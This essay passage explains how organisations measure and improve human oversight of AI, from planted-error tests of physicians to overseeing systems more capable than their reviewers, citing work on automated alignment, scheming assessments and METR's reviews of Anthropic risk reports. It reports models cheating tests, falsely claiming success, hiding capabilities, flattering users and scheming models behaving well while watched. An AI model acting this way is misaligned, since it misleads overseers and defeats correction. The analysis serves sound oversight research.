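Suppose a hospital plants 50 wrong answers about common illnesses and 50 about rare ones. The physician catches 40 of the first (80%) and 20 of the second (40%). If she catches a share p of n planted errors, the usual 95% margin of error is

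±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a range of 69% to 91% for common illnesses and 26% to 54% for rare ones. The gap is 40 points, give or take 18, so the hospital can be confident that her ability drops on rare illnesses. With only ten errors in each subject, the same percentages would give a gap of anywhere from 1 to 79 points.

| Errors planted in one subject | 95% range if she catches half |
|---|---|
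| 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 25 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 45% to 55% |

About 50 errors per subject are therefore enough to find a large drop in a reviewer's catch rate, but not a small one. To have a good chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 80% in one subject from 70% in another, the hospital would need nearly 300 errors in each. Even if the reviewer caught all 50, she might still miss up to about 6% of such errors.

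Planting test answers takes time. If they make up 5% of what a physician reviews, the hospital needs 1,000 answers in a subject to plant 50. It could plant them more densely, but she might notice and start reading more carefully than usual. Pooling results from several physicians with similar training is quicker but would hide differences between them.

The hospital should also have a specialist confirm some correct answers, to find out how often the physician rejects those. It can then estimate how many errors the AI makes in her ordinary work, where nobody has the right answers. Kim and colleagues used this correction, known as Rogan–Gladen, for an AI judge whose mistakes they had measured:

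true error rate = (share rejected − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If she rejects 16% of ordinary answers about rare illnesses and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, then with her catch rate of 40%, the estimated share of the AI's answers that are wrong is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10), or 20%. She misses 60% of those errors, so about one in seven of the answers she approves is wrong. These estimates are rough, since the uncertainty in her catch rate alone would allow a true error rate between 14% and 37%. If she rejected wrong answers exactly as often as correct ones, the formula would divide by zero, because her rejections would carry no information about how many errors there were.

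Planted errors can also be misleadingly easy to catch. A dose ten times too large is simple to invent, and most physicians would notice it. Recchia and colleagues warn that errors people introduce on purpose may differ from those of a deceptive model. Training on human approval also tends to remove obvious errors from a model's output. The best test items are probably mistakes that the model made and only a specialist noticed, such as the 1% figure.

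Once the hospital knows which topics the physician catches fewer errors on, it can send those questions to someone else. A genetic counsellor could review all the answers about inherited chromosome disorders, and the physician could keep those about blood pressure. This is cheaper than having specialists read everything, and it doesn't rely on the physician noticing that an answer is beyond her.

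An organisation can also use the AI's own confidence to choose which cases to send to people. Jain and colleagues' AI checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences in their test when it decided alone. They then kept its verdict only where its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people, who decided by majority vote. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those people could see the quotations the checker had found.

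This caught only errors the checker was unsure about. The published figures imply that the checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them in sentences it was confident about, which no person reviewed. Routing by subject could catch some of those if the hospital had measured the AI's accuracy in each subject. Even a confident answer about chromosome 21 would then go to the counsellor.

The boundary also moves as reviewers gain practice. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, unaided workers' accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75% to 83%. By then, the quotations no longer helped them on the sentences the checker was unsure about, and seeing its full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. A hospital would therefore have to repeat its measurements as its reviewers learn, and again whenever it adopts a new model, because the new model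 will make different mistakes.

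## What this means for overseeing systems more capable than their reviewers

A hospital can find out which errors its physician misses because someone else, such as a genetic counsellor, knows the right answers. If an AI system knew more than anyone the hospital could ask, nobody could provide those answers, and the hospital could judge the system's work by little except whether people approved of it.

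By Bayes' rule, a reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by

(share of right answers she approves) / (share of wrong answers she approves)

If a reviewer approves wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, her approval is evidence only of what she finds convincing. People who oversee a system that knows more than they do need to approve right answers at a much higher rate than wrong ones on questions they couldn't have answered themselves.

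### Is checking easier than producing?

The main reason for hope is that people can often check an answer they could not have found. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 by trying one prime after another takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For a number with hundreds of digits, a computer can still do the multiplication instantly, while trying every prime would take longer than the age of the universe.

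Reviewers can also use a computer to check some proofs, and a thorough set of tests to check code, though tests can miss things. These methods work no matter who produced the answer or how persuasive they are.

Claims that an AI system is safe are mostly claims that something never happens, which are harder to check than claims that something happened. If a model lies to a user, anyone can see it by reading the transcript, but no transcript can show that the model will never lie. Suppose testers run it 10,000 times and catch no lies. If it behaves the same way in ordinary use, they can be 95% confident that it lies less than about 3 times in 10,000, which still allows 300 lies in a million uses. If it can tell when it is being tested, they can't conclude even that, because it may behave differently in ordinary use.

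### Choosing an expert without being one

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks the hopeful argument also fails for a more ordinary reason. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length why this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

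Wentworth argues that people who ask an AI to solve alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) would be in the client's position. They might misunderstand a good expert or pick a bad one, because it takes some expertise to tell real experts from confident impostors. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who observed that if you aren't a good programmer, you can't tell who the good programmers are. People who can't recognise expert work will also fail to reward it reliably when an AI is trained on their approval.

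The client may also never discover that anything went wrong, in which case they can't improve the process in the usual way, by seeing what fails and fixing it.

Better tools can help people review AI research, but the designers of those tools need to know which mistakes reviewers make. Wentworth tells a story about pilots who kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever looked just like the one for the flaps. Putting a small rubber wheel on the lever solved the problem, but the designer first had to know which mistake the pilots were making.

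Wentworth mainly advises the client to learn the subject, since even partial knowledge helps. The radiology reports support this, because physicians from other specialties caught far more errors than people with no medical training did.

A commenter on Wentworth's essay objects that it neglects the principle that validation is easier than generation. The commenter argues that if this principle were mostly false, public debate wouldn't work at all, and someone who had really solved alignment would find it no easier to convince people than someone with a wrong solution. The commenter doubts that we live in such a world, but still thinks outsourcing would require great caution, with small steps, long reflection on each proposal and protections against deception that nobody yet knows how to build.

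The objection shows that Wentworth's argument can't hold in every case. But people often accept good ideas because someone tests them, so it matters a great deal whether anyone can test the ideas an AI proposes.

### Research that people cannot reliably judge

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next one safe. At every step, the agents and their human colleagues produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents aren't sabotaging the research, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

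The argument depends on **hard-to-supervise tasks**, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria without being hard to supervise. People reliably recognise a picture of a bus, though few could define exactly what makes it one. They are much worse at judging what a new experiment implies for a whole field of research.

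Alignment research involves a lot of this second kind of judgement. A developer can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to decide how much they can infer about the powerful model from each result, and combine many uncertain results into one estimate. Research that aims to make models more capable is easier to judge, because the developer can usually run the new model on a benchmark.

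Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find, partly because training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. For example, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" in an experiment testing whether another model is scheming, which would reveal the test to that model. Such mistakes may become much easier to catch once someone has described them, as invented citations did when scientists had a checklist.

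No checklist would help with arguments that people can't follow at all. An AI system might base its case for a model's safety on concepts that humans don't have, or on patterns across more data than anyone could read. The proof checker Lean could let people trust a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was too long for anyone to follow, but there is no equivalent tool for checking a claim that a model will behave well.

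AI agents can produce far more research than people have time to read carefully. Once agents start designing the measures of success for later work, a flaw in one measure can affect all the work that relies on it.

The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments of its own, but it cites developers' tests in which models misrepresented their work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Developers evidently caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures show that models produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them. It is still unknown how much of that work would get past reviewers on a task nobody can check.

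### Ten studies with one hidden assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

Suppose that, before any research, there is a 20% chance that an agent is scheming. Each of ten studies always clears an honest agent and has a 50% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming one. If the studies are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, and ten clean results reduce the probability that the agent is scheming to about 0.02%.

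Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming agent passes every time. The chance that a scheming agent passes n studies is then

m = 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1

and after n clean results the probability that the agent is scheming is

0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8)

| Clean results | Chance of scheming if studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
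|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

With the shared assumption, ten studies reduce the risk little more than three independent ones would, and someone who treated them as independent would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about 100. Another 90 studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Adding one study that was no better than the others but didn't depend on the assumption would halve the risk, to 1.2%.

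The risk also depends heavily on how likely the assumption is to be false. With ten clean results, the risk is 0.3% if that likelihood is 1%, and 7% if it is 30%. Real reviewers may have no good way to estimate that likelihood, and they may not know that the studies share an assumption.

Debate and similar methods have trouble catching this kind of mistake, because there may be no faulty step in any of the ten studies for a judge to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods are good at breaking a problem into parts but have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain parts that depend on each other.

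Developers' other option is to train AI systems on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to harder ones. For instance, they could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. And to confirm that the skill had carried over, someone would have to be able to judge the harder task.

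Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers use tasks that specialists can judge and outsiders can't, as in sandwiching, or ask AI agents to work on research questions that were settled after the agents' training cutoff. In both cases someone knows the answer, so researchers could at least measure how often an assessment is wrong.

### Finding mistakes afterwards

Science has made progress even though scientists' judgement has always been flawed. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up this belief after an 1887 experiment by Michelson and Morley and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues, who use this example, note that correcting errors this way works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in fields like psychology.

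If developers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, they may release it, and the first clear evidence of their mistake could be the harm it does. Physicists, by contrast, could be wrong about the aether for decades without endangering anyone.

People notice many AI failures while the harm is still tolerable, as they did with GPT-4o's excessive flattery. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, other problems may also appear in a mild form before they become dangerous. A scheming model is harder to catch this way because it would have a reason to behave well until its scheme could succeed. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how many failures are of this kind. This is one of their main disagreements, and observing well-behaved models can't settle it.

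Checking results also lets society manage experts whose work most people can't judge. A patient doesn't need to understand surgery, because a hospital can count how many of a surgeon's patients recover. In Goldman's terms, the surgeon's technique is esoteric to the patient but the results are exoteric. Even the 1% figure could be tested this way. If the true risk for such patients were 10%, doctors who followed 100 pregnancies would expect about ten affected children instead of one. They would find the error, but only after some families had made decisions based on the wrong figure.

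Licensing, second opinions and records of past results all depend on people seeing enough outcomes to learn from them. These safeguards are therefore useful for most of what AI systems do at work, but they offer much less protection against failures that would be unacceptable even once.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about the research itself. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine the book or find out who wrote it and how. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and people rely more on the process when they are less able to judge the output.

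Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is empirical and looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people do so mainly by thinking about it, and they already disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using the automated research to do a huge amount of work testing ways to evaluate conceptual research.

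Carlsmith wants AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is a more modest aim than controlling a superintelligence. He argues that if people could solve the alignment problem unaided, they must be able to recognise good research on it. He admits that this argument has a weakness, because people usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and similar evidence about an AI system may be harder to get.

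Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that empirical work is less straightforward than it looks. Someone testing a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the test and how to interpret an ambiguous result. People who distrust one of these decisions can rerun the experiment, as in other sciences, if the model is safe to test, but they can't run it on a more capable model that doesn't exist yet. Carlsmith's plan would therefore improve the evidence considerably, but someone would still have to judge whether that evidence applied to the next model.

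### Outside experts and a developer's safety claim

A recent case shows how far outside specialists can get. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger from the company's own models. One of its main sections argued that misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The company's previous report had called this risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

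Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but made no redactions.

The reviewers could use the report to examine whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions. They also saw examples left out of the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not independently inspect the tests and records behind the report, so they had to take Anthropic's description of those largely on trust.

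The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

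Limited ability is easier for outsiders to confirm than good intentions. If a model keeps failing at tasks it would have to complete to cause a catastrophe, testers and ordinary users can see it fail, and its motives matter less. Good behaviour is ambiguous, because a model that behaves well only when observed could leave the same record as an honest one. Evidence of limited ability isn't perfect either, since a model could hide what it can do. Anthropic argues in its report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, but lists as a limitation that it may have underestimated what they can do.

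METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had relied on too small a staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. If METR had seen only the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence that the model couldn't do the work, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports of the model doing it.

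This kind of reassurance will not last if models keep improving. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

For the November work, METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could see this evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained uncertain about it. Readers of the published assessment can't see most of it, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

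Ajeya Cotra, who proposed sandwiching and now works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims. She says the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

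Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists outside the industry can form their own views. If those scientists start from different assumptions, their work could be valuable for the same reason as the additional study in the calculation. *Anthropic's report* also includes a review by Claude of the report's risk assessment. Claude may well find mistakes in the assessment, but it is poorly placed to provide independent evidence of its own safety.

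### A legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. They must also be able to keep automation bias in mind, which the article mentions explicitly. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

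These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that, according to the law firm Cooley, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law regulates.

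The law should help most where competent people are available and the main danger is that they don't look closely, as with a system that grades students' work. But the Greek teachers were competent and still left a harsh grade too low. Awareness isn't enough either. In Google DeepMind's experiment, people did worse after seeing an AI checker's wrong verdicts, despite a warning.

When an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person accepted one false match in five and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in 25. If the same resemblances fooled them both, the second person would catch almost none of the false matches the first had accepted.

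The Act also covers systems whose individual outputs nobody can check. Suppose a life insurer's AI estimates that an applicant has a 3% chance of dying within ten years. An underwriter can confirm that the system has the right age and medical history, and can notice if the applicant is unlike anyone in its data. But she can't tell whether the figure should be 3% or 6%. If the system is more accurate than she is, overruling it will usually make the estimate worse.

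Unlike the underwriter, the insurer can check the system's record without anyone having to judge individual answers. If it sells 10,000 policies to people whose estimated risk of dying within ten years is 3%, it should expect about 300 deaths in that time. If 600 people die, the estimates were too low. The insurer could learn this sooner by running the system on old records whose outcomes it already knows.

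Even when nobody can check a system's output, a duty of oversight ensures that somebody has the authority to stop the system and gives the organisation a reason to look for signs that something is wrong. A strict regulator could conclude that a provider may not sell a high-risk system for a use in which no available person can oversee it effectively. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows oversight measures to vary with the risk and context, and sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Until regulators or courts decide what counts as effective oversight, an organisation could appoint a qualified person who approves nearly everything and argue that it has complied.
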